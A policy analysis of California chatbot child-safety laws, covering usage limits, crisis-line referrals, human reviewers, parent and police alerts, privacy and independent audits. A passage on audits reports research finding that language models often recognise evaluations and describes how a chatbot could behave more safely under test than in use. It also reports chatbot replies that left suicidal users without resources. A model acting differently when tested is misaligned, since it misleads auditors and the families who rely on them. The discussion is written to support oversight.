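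Governments have tried compulsory limits on online games. South Korea barred under-16s from playing between midnight and 6 am from 2011. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy* (Choi et al., 2018) found no practically meaningful effect on adolescents' internet use or sleep, and the government later abolished the rule. In 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. *No Evidence That Chinese Playtime Mandates Reduced Heavy Gaming* (Zendle et al., 2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no fall in heavy gaming afterwards. The data didn't record players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a reduction among children.

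These results are discouraging for Adam's Law but not decisive. Children can't dismiss its limits as they can TikTok's, and the limits apply at any hour, unlike South Korea's. But a child can still avoid them by borrowing an adult's account, which probably weakened the Asian rules too.

Whether less use would improve children's mental health is a separate question. Hunt and colleagues (2018), in *No More FOMO*, randomly assigned 143 students either to carry on as usual or to limit three social media apps to ten minutes each per day. After three weeks, the students with limits reported less loneliness and depression. But Ferguson (2024), in *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health?*, combined 27 social media experiments and found an average effect close to zero. Findings about social media also may not apply to chatbots, which respond to what a teenager says about her own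 life, whereas a feed mostly shows her other people's lives.

The hour limit is therefore best defended as a modest precaution that parents can adjust. It may free some time for sleep or friends, but it inconveniences a child with a long homework assignment. It is not a crisis measure, and a legislature that relied on it as one would leave children unprotected during the most dangerous minutes of a conversation.

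## Bringing in crisis lines, human reviewers, parents or police

Pauses and time limits stop the chatbot, but a person in danger usually needs help from another person. An operator that detects a crisis can connect the user to a crisis line, have its own staff read the conversation, alert a parent or call the police. The table compares three Californian texts on each option.

| Route | SB 243 (all users) | AB 1988 (all users, not enacted) | Adam's Law (children) |
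|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | Operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts | Operator must show ways to call, text or chat with 988 | Operator must give a referral; a direct connection is one of two options when a threat is imminent |
| Human reviewer | No duty | An employee or agent must review the chat before a pause can end | No duty |
| Parent | No duty | Left to the operator's policy | Notice is the other option when a threat is imminent, and a duty once the operator knows of a resulting death or serious self-harm |
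| Police | No duty | Left to the operator's policy | No duty |

### Crisis lines

A referral can be just a phone number on the screen. Adam's Law describes a better option, "streamlined access to connect directly" with 988 or an equivalent line. But the text on GovBuddy also accepts a connection made through the child's own device, so a link that opens the phone's dialler would arguably qualify, even though it may differ from a displayed number by only one tap.

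No published trial appears to have tested whether that tap affects chatbot users. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, a randomised trial with 772 respondents, about a third used a direct link to a helpline and most of the others left the page. Adding a step meant to ease doubts about calling made no significant difference.

People's reasons for not calling suggest that convenience is only part of the problem. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, studied Koko, a peer-support app that flags posts from users who may be in crisis. Only 21.8 percent said they were "very likely" to use the crisis services the app had just shown them. The others most often said they just wanted to chat or their thoughts were too intense, and a faster connection doesn't help with either problem.

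Responding to those doubts may help more. Jaroszewski and colleagues had the app ask reluctant users about their concerns and then address them, for example by explaining that lifeline calls very rarely bring the police. Reported use of crisis services rose by 23 percent. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources*, found a much larger effect from a one-minute exercise shown to social media users. Of those who received it, 78 percent reported using the resources they were given, compared with 39 percent of those who received only the 988 number.

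Both results rely on what users said they did, and a co-founder of Koko helped write both papers. In the earlier trial, only 41 percent of participants answered the follow-up questions. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar tool with 36 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. The tool appeared 221 times in total, and none of the adults reported using a crisis service afterwards. The researchers had set a low threshold for showing it, so many of those adults may not have been in acute danger. But they saw it about six times each, and a chatbot would also repeat itself to someone who talks about suicide every night. This makes it easier to understand OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT urged Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

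A chatbot could at least ask this user why she won't call and vary its approach accordingly. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, recommend designing chatbots as bridges to other people, and note that few users take up a hotline referral when it appears out of context. This is an argument against a silent pause like the one in AB 1988, which would have replaced the conversation with a fixed message when the user might have needed persuading.

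Crisis lines are probably worth connecting users to. According to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026), researchers counted 35,529 suicides among Americans aged 15 to 34 after 988 launched in July 2022, when earlier trends predicted 39,901. Suicides fell by 18.2 percent in the ten states where calls grew most and by 10.6 percent in the ten where they grew least. The size of the second drop suggests that something besides 988 contributed. The gap between the groups is better evidence for 988, but a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* pointed out that states with more calls may also have invested more in prevention generally.

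Many crisis line callers also don't follow through on referrals. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 654 callers whom counsellors had referred to health care. Overall, 41.9 percent followed through. The rate was 77 percent among callers already in treatment and 26 percent among the rest. Someone who confides in a chatbot because she has no therapist is therefore in the group less likely to follow through on a phone referral.

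Crisis line capacity is another problem. *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* reports 8.3 million contacts with 988 between June 2024 and July 2025, or roughly 150,000 a week. In the earlier worked example, a crisis detector for ChatGPT correctly flagged 1.14 million people a week worldwide. If a fifth of them were in the United States, and 22 percent of those contacted 988, the line would receive about 50,000 contacts a week from them, or a third of its recent volume. Some of these people already contact 988, so the increase would be smaller.

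OpenAI tells users who find a helpline busy to keep trying or to switch to text or chat. Scientific American reports that most states have no permanent funding for their 988 centres, and the federal government has cut funding for a specialised service for LGBTQ+ youth. Neither AB 1988 nor Adam's Law funds crisis lines.

### Human reviewers

AB 1988 would have let an operator's own moderator decide what happened after a pause began. The bill's text on GovBuddy doesn't require the moderator to have any training, licence or experience. The moderator could be any "agent" of the operator, including a contractor's employee in another country.

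According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill required "a human to take a hard look at the flagged conversation" but didn't dictate the outcome. If the operator's policy allowed it, a moderator could have cancelled a suicidal user's account and told nobody without breaking the law. The bill also didn't require the moderator to speak to the user.

This is an odd gap, because the bill's own findings describe chatbots as unsuitable for assessing risk. It would have moved that task to a person without any check that the person could do it. A better version would require training in suicide risk and give moderators a clinician to consult about difficult cases.

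Adam's Law doesn't require a human reviewer. Its stronger duty begins when "the operator determines" that a threat is credible and imminent, and an operator could let software decide. OpenAI said in September 2025 that a small, specially trained team checks signs of self-harm on teenagers' accounts before it alerts parents. That check should prevent some false alarms, but it also delays the alerts.

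Software and human reviewers can share the work of identifying crises, as they did in Koko's system. When the software classified a post as a crisis with more than 95 percent confidence, that classification stood without human review. Three trained moderators independently reviewed the less certain posts and returned their judgements in 77 seconds on average.

Reviewers can't rely only on the user's own account. About a third of the people Koko flagged as in crisis said the system was mistaken or they had been writing about somebody else. Yet 41 percent of those who called it a mistake and later answered the follow-up reported using a crisis service, so some had probably been in crisis all along.

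### How many reviewers an operator would need

The detection example produced about 9.1 million flagged users a week, most of them wrongly flagged. Under a rule like AB 1988, only a second flag leads to a review. Suppose that one flagged user in ten triggers a second flag, and that each review takes five minutes:

1. One-tenth of 9.1 million is 910,000 reviews a week.
2. At five minutes each, they take 4.55 million minutes, or about 75,800 hours.
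3. Dividing by a 40-hour week gives roughly 1,900 full-time reviewers.

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption changed | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,900 |
| One flagged user in two triggers a second flag | 9,500 |
| One flagged user in 100 does | 190 |
| A review takes 15 minutes | 5,700 |
| Reviewers spend 30 hours a week reading | 2,500 |
| The detector's specificity is 99.9%, not 99% | 400 |

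Improving the detector saves far more labour than hurrying the reviewers, which would also be dangerous. Koko's three moderators at 77 seconds each take just under four minutes in total, which gives some support to the five-minute assumption. But Koko's users write short posts, whereas a moderator assessing someone like Adam Raine might need to read months of conversation.

These totals cover ChatGPT's users worldwide, but a California law would reach only users in California. If half the state's residents used ChatGPT every week, they would make up about one-fortieth of the 800 million users in the example, and the operator would need about 50 reviewers. A company of OpenAI's size could afford even the worldwide total of 1,900 reviewers. At an assumed $100,000 each per year, they would cost $190 million, or about 24 cents per weekly user.

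Waiting times are a more serious problem than cost. Fifty people working 40 hours a week would put about 12 on duty at any moment, and if crises cluster late at night, a queue would form when waiting is most dangerous. The operator would have to staff for the busiest hours rather than the average. It would also have to support reviewers who read about suicide all day. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by content moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health.

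### Parents

Adam's Law gives the operator a choice. If it determines that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm, it must take "at least one" of these actions:

- If the child's account is linked to a parent's, notify the parent as soon as practicable, provided that this does not risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child about the notice.
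- Give the child a way to connect directly to 988 or an equivalent crisis line.

An operator that provides the connection meets this duty even if it never contacts a linked parent. If the child has no linked parent, or if the danger is at home, the crisis line is the only option left.

News coverage has sometimes described the law as stricter than it is. On the day Newsom signed it, Lecher wrote that an operator whose chatbot detects a threat of self-harm "will be required to alert parents". This description is closer to the June version of the bill, which, according to the Assembly committee, required operators to notify linked parents by default within 12 hours. A parent who relies on such reports may link accounts and wrongly assume that nothing has happened because no alert has arrived.

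Operators have several reasons to offer the crisis line rather than notify a parent. A mistaken alert can frighten a family, and an alert to an abusive parent can do much more harm. The law's record-keeping rule may also influence operators, because it covers conversations that a family's lawyer would want. Once an operator has notified a parent, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and may not delete the child's account during that time. Read literally, the rule doesn't apply to an operator that only offers the crisis line, unless the operator learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

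Yet a parent can do things that a phone counsellor cannot, such as sitting with the child all night, making the house safer and driving to a hospital. The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam to hide his suicidal thoughts from them. For a child with a reasonably safe home, alerting a parent is probably the most useful of these responses, and a law that lets the operator skip it protects such children much less than it could.

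Some children don't have such a home. Among Koko users who confirmed that they were in crisis, about 3 percent named abuse as their main problem. That figure leaves out abused users who chose "suicidal ideation" from the menu, as well as a gay teenager who fears what his parents would do if they read his messages. The exception in Adam's Law applies only if the operator recognises the danger, which a child may never have mentioned.

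In California, human therapists can counsel children aged 12 and over without a parent's consent in many cases. They must involve a parent unless, after consulting the child, they judge this inappropriate. A chatbot operator doesn't have to consult the child before it sends an alert. Legislators could require this, or let a child choose another trusted adult in advance. Zane Shamblin's parents want a similar arrangement for adult users, with reports going to their emergency contacts.

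Adam's Law requires operators to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may hear about signs of danger. The warning is fair to the child, but a frightened child can also learn from it what not to type.

### Police

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account about eight months before the attack, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence. The company considered reporting the account to the police but concluded that it did not meet the threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened this threshold because someone planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules.

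Nobody can know whether a report from OpenAI would have prevented the killings. Police said they had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there that were later returned. A report might have changed how they saw those visits, or they might have just added it to their existing file.

The new test will produce more reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone, and a police visit can put them at risk. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites research linking police involvement in such crises to arrests, injuries and shootings. About one in five people killed in the shootings recorded in the Washington Post's database of fatal US police shootings had signs of mental illness. In June 2020, a police officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during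 a wellness check.

These deaths don't show how often welfare checks end in harm, because that would also require a count of the checks that ended safely. But operators handle so many cases that even a small risk matters. If reviewers in the staffing example referred only 1 percent of their 910,000 weekly cases to police, police would receive 9,100 reports a week.

The case for calling the police is strongest when a user threatens someone else, because the potential victim isn't in the conversation to seek help and a crisis counsellor can't physically protect them. When only the user is at risk, the operator can try other options first. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it might refer imminent threats against others to the police but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Three weeks later, Altman announced an exception: if a user under 18 was suicidal and the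 company couldn't reach the parents, it would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm.

Neither SB 243 nor Adam's Law regulates these decisions, so a company can change its threshold at any time. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked AI companies to publish a protocol defining whether and when they report threats of violence and self-harm to the police, parents and mental health professionals. Legislators could require companies to publish one without setting the threshold themselves. Users would then know when their messages might be reported, and a court could check whether the company had followed its own protocol.

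### The privacy of monitored conversations

Software has to examine everyone's conversations to find the few people in crisis. Some of what it flags then goes to strangers, parents or the police. This may most affect people who chose a chatbot to avoid involving other people. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis and found that they did so partly because they feared stigma or didn't want to burden anyone. The respondents were volunteers, so the survey can't show how common these motives are.

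Critics add that monitoring may backfire, because people who expect someone to intervene will stop disclosing. Coppersmith and colleagues raise the same worry about research participants, but cite a study of phone calls to people at risk that found mixed evidence for it. Chatbot users may react more strongly than participants in such studies, who have agreed to monitoring by a team they have some reason to trust.

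A common reply is that companies already monitor conversations. OpenAI says in its content moderation policy, which the Assembly committee quotes, that it uses classifiers and other automated systems to find violations and that its staff may review flagged content. A legal duty would therefore add little scanning at OpenAI. It would matter much more to a company that wanted to offer conversations its staff could not read. AB 1988 would have made such a product almost impossible to offer in California, because it would have required monitoring of every companion chatbot and human review of every pause.

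However, a classifier could detect a crisis on the user's phone and display a crisis line's number without sending the company any data. A legislature could require this for all users and allow human review only when the software finds a specific and imminent threat. Users would lose very little privacy to the on-device check, and the privacy lost to human review would be weighed against a life at risk.

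Where people read conversations, the law can limit how much they see and how long the company keeps the conversations. A moderator could first see only the flagged passage, without the user's name, and open more of the conversation only if the passage was unclear. AB 1988 instead required review "in context" and a record of every credible crisis expression. It excluded identifying details from the annual report to the state but set no deadline for deleting the operator's own records.

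Deleting everything quickly would also do harm, since the Raines could not have described Adam's conversations in such detail without the logs. But keeping logs can expose users, as happened when the Tumbler Ridge chats were released under a court order. Adam's Law restricts what an operator may do with a child's personal information, generally to purposes such as running the service, protecting safety and complying with the law. AB 1988 had no such limit for adults, so it would not have stopped an operator from training its next model on the record of an adult's crisis.

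## Requiring independent audits

An operator's staff and software handle most crises out of public view. A parent can check whether a chatbot displays a crisis line but can't find out how many crises its detector missed or how long a flagged conversation waited for a reviewer. An independent audit could provide some of that information. The Raines want one every quarter, and Adam's Law requires one every two years.

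### What an auditor can examine

The simplest audit checks documents. The auditor confirms that the operator has a written crisis protocol, has published what the law requires, and has covered every item on the statute's list. Two competent auditors should reach the same result, but this kind of audit doesn't test whether anyone follows the protocol.

Checking whether an operator follows its procedures takes more work. An auditor might draw 200 cases in which the operator found an imminent threat to a child, then check whether each child received a direct link to a crisis line or a linked parent received a notice. The auditor could also interview reviewers and compare their shifts with when flags arrived. Financial auditors routinely do similar work, and it can expose a company that ignores its own policy.

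An audit that only checks whether a company followed its own policy is much less useful when the policy is bad. An auditor examining Adam Raine's account in April 2025 could have found hundreds of flagged messages and no interrupted conversation, and still have reported that OpenAI followed its procedures, if those procedures didn't call for an interruption.

An auditor can also test the product by posing as users in crisis and grading the replies. Common Sense Media did this with ChatGPT for Teens and found that alerts to parents often failed to arrive. A review of OpenAI's written policies would probably have missed that. But testers must decide which conversations to simulate and what counts as a good reply. OpenAI's clinicians agreed on what counts as a good reply only about three-quarters of the time.

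Real conversations would be better evidence than simulated ones, but those involving a crisis are hard to find. An auditor who relies on the operator's flags will see only the crises that its detector caught. Finding the rest would require searching unflagged conversations. If 0.15 percent of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, she would need to search a week of chats from about 200,000 randomly chosen users to find 300 such people. Software would have to do most of the reading, and none of those users would have expected an auditor to see their messages.

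### The audit clauses of Adam's Law

Adam's Law mainly requires an audit of documents and procedures. The text on GovBuddy defines a child safety audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, and systems" an operator needs to comply. The auditor must describe the operator's safeguards and include documentation of the testing done to see whether they work. The text does not require the auditor to run her own tests.

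The auditor has a right to see "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit, which might not include the model or unflagged conversations. The operator can require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying, to protect trade secrets, security or users' privacy.

A chatbot already on the market must have its first audit by 1 January 2029, 18 months after the main child protections take effect. A chatbot launched after that date needs an audit before its release. Audits then recur every two years. An operator must also commission one before a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. Because this requirement depends on the operator's own assessment, the operator has an incentive to conclude that the risk hasn't increased.

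Operators with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are exempt until 2032. Character.AI, the product in the Garcia case, earned far less than that, so its operator would have been exempt.

The statute contains two versions of its audit section, and only one can take effect. The second version applies if AB 1405, a separate law on AI auditors, is in effect by 1 January 2027. Newsom signed AB 1405 the day before Adam's Law, and it should be in effect by then under California's normal timetable.

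Only the first version requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The official digest printed with the statute describes this requirement but doesn't mention that it probably won't apply, so summaries based on the digest are likely to be wrong. The first version also sets detailed rules on the auditor's independence and requires the report to disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The second version leaves those subjects to AB 1405.

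According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must give the operator a report that includes:

- the scope and results of the audit, with the documents needed to support the results
- possible remedies for each deficiency, where appropriate
- the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in her access
- a signed and dated statement that the audit followed AB 1405.

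The disclosure of limitations improves on the first version because an auditor who never tested the chatbot may have to say so. The signed statement is weaker than a certification under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, so it would seldom have applied to a careless auditor. A registered auditor who breaks AB 1405's rules can lose their registration and be referred to the Attorney General.

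AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work or having a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An individual can't audit a company where she had significant responsibility for the same subject in the previous 12 months. She can't seek a job there during the audit. An earlier draft would have made her wait 12 months after the audit, but the final text lets her accept a job the day after it ends.

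AB 1405 also has a timing problem. Its independence rules apply to registered auditors, and registration becomes compulsory on 1 January 2029. Existing chatbots must have their first audit by the same date, so nearly all of those audits could take place before auditors have to follow the rules. Adam's Law would still require an "independent third-party auditor" but doesn't define "independent". The agency running the registry could reduce the problem by opening it early, though auditors would have little reason to register before they had to.

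Within 30 business days of getting the audit report, the operator must send the Attorney General its own summary, with an officer's statement that the summary is accurate. Within 90 days, it must also post a "high-level summary" on its website. The Attorney General doesn't automatically receive the full report but can obtain it "for cause", a term the law doesn't define. The operator may redact trade secrets and private details if it gives its reasons.

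A press release on the California State Senate website, issued before Newsom signed the bill, promised audits "with findings submitted to the California Attorney General". That is accurate only if a summary written by the company counts as findings. The Attorney General needs cause to see the audit report, which may itself contain the best evidence of cause. But the summary must cover any material deviations from the law, so an honest one could provide cause, as could the complaint system that the Attorney General must set up by 2028.

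### How the audit clauses changed

The table compares the signed law with the bill as it stood in June 2026 and as amended on 17 August. CalMatters (2026) reproduces both earlier versions.

| Subject | June | 17 August | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Auditors certified by the Attorney General | A competent outsider with no financial interest in the operator | An independent outsider, with further rules in AB 1405 |
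| First audit of an existing chatbot | 180 days after the Attorney General adopts rules, so about mid-2028 if the rules met their deadline | July 2027 | January 2029 |
| Later audits | Every year | Every two years, and before any substantial modification | Every two years, and before a substantial modification that increases risk |
| Subject of the report | Compliance, under the Attorney General's rules | Whether the operator "substantially complied" | Whether it "established and adhered to policies and practices" |
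| What the Attorney General receives | Full report | Full report | Operator's summary, or the full report for cause |
| What the public sees | Annual state report summarising every audit | The audit report, with redactions | Operator's high-level summary |
| Researchers | Could receive information on the Attorney General's terms | Could receive information on the Attorney General's terms | No access |

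Most of the amendments match requests that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in July, although no public document shows which request led to which amendment. Oakland Privacy had suggested the two-year cycle, and CalChamber's coalition had complained that European law left companies in "a continuous loop of auditing".

CalChamber also argued that legislators, not the Attorney General, should define the role of audits. It opposed sharing reports with academics or advocacy groups because of the risk to sensitive information and possible conflicts of interest. TechNet objected to auditors sending proprietary information to the state, even in confidence. The final amendments also added the exemption for smaller operators, which partly addressed the startups' complaint about costs.

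Accountants also got much of what they asked for. The California Society of Certified Public Accountants wanted its members exempt from any new auditing rules because they already answer to a licensing board. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, and complaints against them go to the Board of Accountancy.

The state also had a reason to simplify the system, which was cost. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that running an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year. In its May 2026 analysis of Adam's Law, the committee expected "major costs" each year for the Attorney General's public report on audits, which legislators later dropped.

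Moving to two-year audits was a reasonable compromise, but removing researchers' access to the audit reports was a worse one. Researchers would have been the only readers outside government with no financial tie to the operator, and they could have compared audits across companies. The new wording on what the report must cover may matter even more, because an auditor can now report that a company established and followed suitable policies without deciding whether the chatbot did what the law requires.

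### Self-reporting under SB 243

Legislators replaced the audits in SB 243 with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters over this and other changes, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. They appear to have made the switch in the last weeks of the 2025 session. That year they also dropped independent audits from SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*.

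From July 2027, SB 243 requires each operator to report how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year and to describe its protocols against suicidal content. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. Reporting costs far less than an audit and covers adults, whereas the audits in Adam's Law examine only protections for children.

The referral count is very hard to interpret, though. Two operators could each report 100,000 referrals when one showed a hotline once to each of 100,000 people and the other showed it ten times to each of 10,000. The count also doesn't show how many people in crisis received nothing. An increase from one year to the next could mean that the operator gained users, lowered its detection threshold or repeated the same message more often.

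A fall in the annual count of hotline referrals is just as ambiguous. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT named a hotline less often after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, even though the prompts were the same. If this happened across real conversations, the count would drop, and a reader might conclude that fewer teenagers were in distress.

The referral count can still expose extreme cases. An operator with 50 million users that reports 12 referrals almost certainly has a broken detector or doesn't understand the law. Legislators could make the figures much more useful by requiring operators to report how many different people received a referral, how many people used the product, and how the chatbot performed on a common set of test conversations. An auditor could then check those figures.

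### How many tests are enough

Suppose an auditor runs 300 simulated crises and the chatbot responds properly every time. This doesn't show that the chatbot never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 proper responses is (1 − *p*)^300. A chatbot that fails 1 percent of the time would therefore pass the whole test with probability 0.99^300, or about one time in 20.

The auditor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of clean tests, gives almost the same limit. OpenAI's 2025 estimate implied that 1.2 million people a week were showing signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the table applies the rule to that group.

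| Tests without a failure | Failure rate that could still be true | People failed each week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 12,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 120 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 12 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be much lower. An auditor can also run quite large tests by having one language model play the user and another grade the replies. But graders make mistakes. If one misses one failure in five, 300 tests with no detected failures support a limit of about 1.25 percent instead of 1 percent.

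The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. An auditor who runs 30 scripts ten times each has 300 results, but a chatbot that handles a script well once will probably do so again. In the worst case, those results are little more informative than 30 tests, and the failure rate could be nearly 10 percent. The auditor would need about 300 independent tests per group to support a 1 percent limit separately for each of ten groups, such as Spanish speakers or 13-year-olds.

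Small tests are still very useful for products that fail often. In Common Sense Media's tests, 12 percent of ChatGPT's replies on suicide and self-harm offered no resource. At that failure rate, 30 independent tests would reveal at least one failure about 98 percent of the time. Auditors need thousands of tests only once companies have fixed the obvious problems, so that requirement is a poor reason not to test at all.

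### Why a clean result can mislead

Test results apply only to the version of the product that was tested, and operators change their products constantly. GPT-5's scores on OpenAI's own crisis evaluation rose considerably between August and October 2025. In 2026, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT had almost stopped naming a hotline for depression within about two months. An audit completed just before either change would have been out of date almost immediately, and under Adam's Law the next one might be two years away.

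The law partly deals with this by requiring a new audit before a riskier modification. But an operator may not expect an update to affect crisis responses, particularly if it was meant to make the chatbot less wordy or better at mathematics. A cheaper safeguard would be to rerun a fixed set of crisis tests after every update and give the auditor the results. The auditor could then investigate sudden changes without repeating the whole audit.

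Tests can also leave out the situations that matter most. A chatbot could respond perfectly in 3,000 short tests where simulated users state their distress plainly, and still fail a user who, like Adam Raine, talks to it for months. Auditors can reduce this risk by basing their tests on real cases, with permission from users or their families.

The chatbot may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models a mixture of test conversations and real ones and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. Newer models are probably better at this. A good result is less reassuring if the model can recognise the test, although recognising it doesn't prove that the model will behave better.

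An operator could deliberately make its chatbot behave more safely during audits than in ordinary use, much as Volkswagen used software that detected emissions tests on its diesel cars. The same gap could arise by accident if a company trains its model on conversations that resemble the tests. Auditors can make cheating harder by using ordinary accounts that the operator can't identify, keeping the test scripts secret, and comparing the results with a sample of real conversations.

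### What other audit laws have achieved

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an annual bias audit and publish a summary. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and an outsider usually can't tell whether an employer without a report is exempt or ignoring the rule.

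Weak supervision made this worse. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies it reviewed. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The agency relied mostly on complaints, but a rejected applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved. Parents are similarly unlikely to know that a chatbot update should have triggered an audit.

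Adam's Law has a clearer trigger than New York's, since most large operators will know they need a first audit by 2029. The operator's judgement matters more for later updates. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by requiring each operator to publish the date of its last audit and explain why any major update since then didn't need another.

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer comparison. Since 2023 it has required the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for annual audits of how they handle illegal content, risks to children and other duties. The auditor's opinion on compliance can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it isn't fully positive, the platform must explain within a month how it will respond. Platforms publish the reports with confidential material removed, which gives Europeans access to far more audit information than Californians will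 have.

The first reports came out in late 2024, more than a year after the duties began to apply to the first platforms. Auditors could easily check whether a complaint form existed or a notice contained the required information, but they found it harder to judge whether a platform had done enough about a broad risk such as harm to young people's mental health, because they had no agreed standard for "enough". An auditor of Adam's Law will face the same difficulty when judging whether a company has "reasonably" reduced the risks to children.

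CalChamber says that European audits have cost companies millions of dollars in outside fees and taken countless hours of staff time, partly because qualified auditors are scarce. This is one side's account, but it is plausible for a global platform with dozens of duties. A chatbot audit under Adam's Law should usually be narrower, since it covers one kind of product and the protections for one group of users.

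The Federal Trade Commission has the longest experience with mandatory audits, and its Facebook case suggests that they can miss serious problems. Under a privacy settlement finalised in 2012, Facebook had to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that the company's controls were working effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement.

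In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), Megan Gray, a former FTC lawyer, traced the weakness to the assessments' design. An assessor could rely heavily on management's claims about the company's controls, confirming only that they seemed reasonable, and so might never discover an abuse that management hadn't mentioned.

The Commission later tightened its data security orders. Assessors had to identify the evidence behind their conclusions, such as their own sampling and interviews, and could not rely mainly on management's statements. The Commission also gained the power to approve the assessor. AB 1405 adopts part of this approach by requiring auditors to document the basis of their results. It doesn't require independent sampling, and California can't reject an operator's choice of a registered auditor.

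### Arguments over cost, secrecy and independence

Without audits, the public learns how a company's safety system works mainly through lawsuits. The 377 flagged messages became known because Adam Raine's parents went to court after his death. An auditor can look for the same kind of failure before anyone dies, and a company that expects an audit has a reason to fix its problems first. The Los Angeles Unified School District supported the twin bill, AB 2023, because outside oversight would ensure that safeguards were "enforced and working as intended", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026).

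TechNet answered that outside audits don't necessarily make products safer than strong internal evaluations do. This is probably true of the best companies, whose researchers know the product better than an auditor would and have full access to it. But outsiders can't tell which companies those are. OpenAI's published figures on long conversations, for example, are hard to reconcile, and an auditor could at least ask how the company produced them.

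CalChamber's most serious objection was that no auditing firm has the expertise to measure a chatbot's effect on children, which academics still dispute after decades of study. The final law largely avoids this problem because the auditor examines policies and controls, which an accountant can do competently, rather than psychological effects. But this makes the audit less informative, and parents will learn little from it about how the chatbot treats a suicidal child.

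Crisis tests would be a good middle course. An auditor can check whether a chatbot offers a hotline to a 14-year-old who says she plans to die tonight without first settling how chatbots affect adolescent development. Clinicians could write the scripts and grading rules, and the auditor could run the tests and report the numbers.

Both sides agree that standards matter. A Chamber witness called AB 1405 "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging an AI auditor's work, according to Citizen Portal, which summarises public meetings. At the same hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses depend on. Accountants, however, have had generations to agree on their standards. Those standards developed alongside compulsory audits, and waiting for perfect AI auditing standards could delay audits indefinitely.

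California has legislated on AI audits before the standards for them are complete. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Newsom signed it alongside SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards making more audits compulsory. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction, but said it would prefer federal requirements.

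Cost is a weaker objection now that smaller operators are exempt until 2032. If an audit cost $2 million, an illustrative figure, and the expense were spread over two years, it would take 0.2 percent of annual revenue from a company at the $500 million threshold. The exemption also has a drawback, because a small companion app with lonely teenage users could be riskier than a large homework assistant. Legislators could have required at least a short set of standard crisis tests from every operator, which might cost a small company very little.

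Companies also have a legitimate interest in secrecy. A full report might reveal how to get around a detector or contain details of a child's conversations. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that California can generally withhold businesses' proprietary information from the public. These concerns are a reason to redact the sensitive parts of a report, as the August version of the bill allowed, but they don't explain why the public can't see how many tests the chatbot failed. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked AI companies for much more openness, including letting outside researchers test products before release and publish the results without the company's approval.

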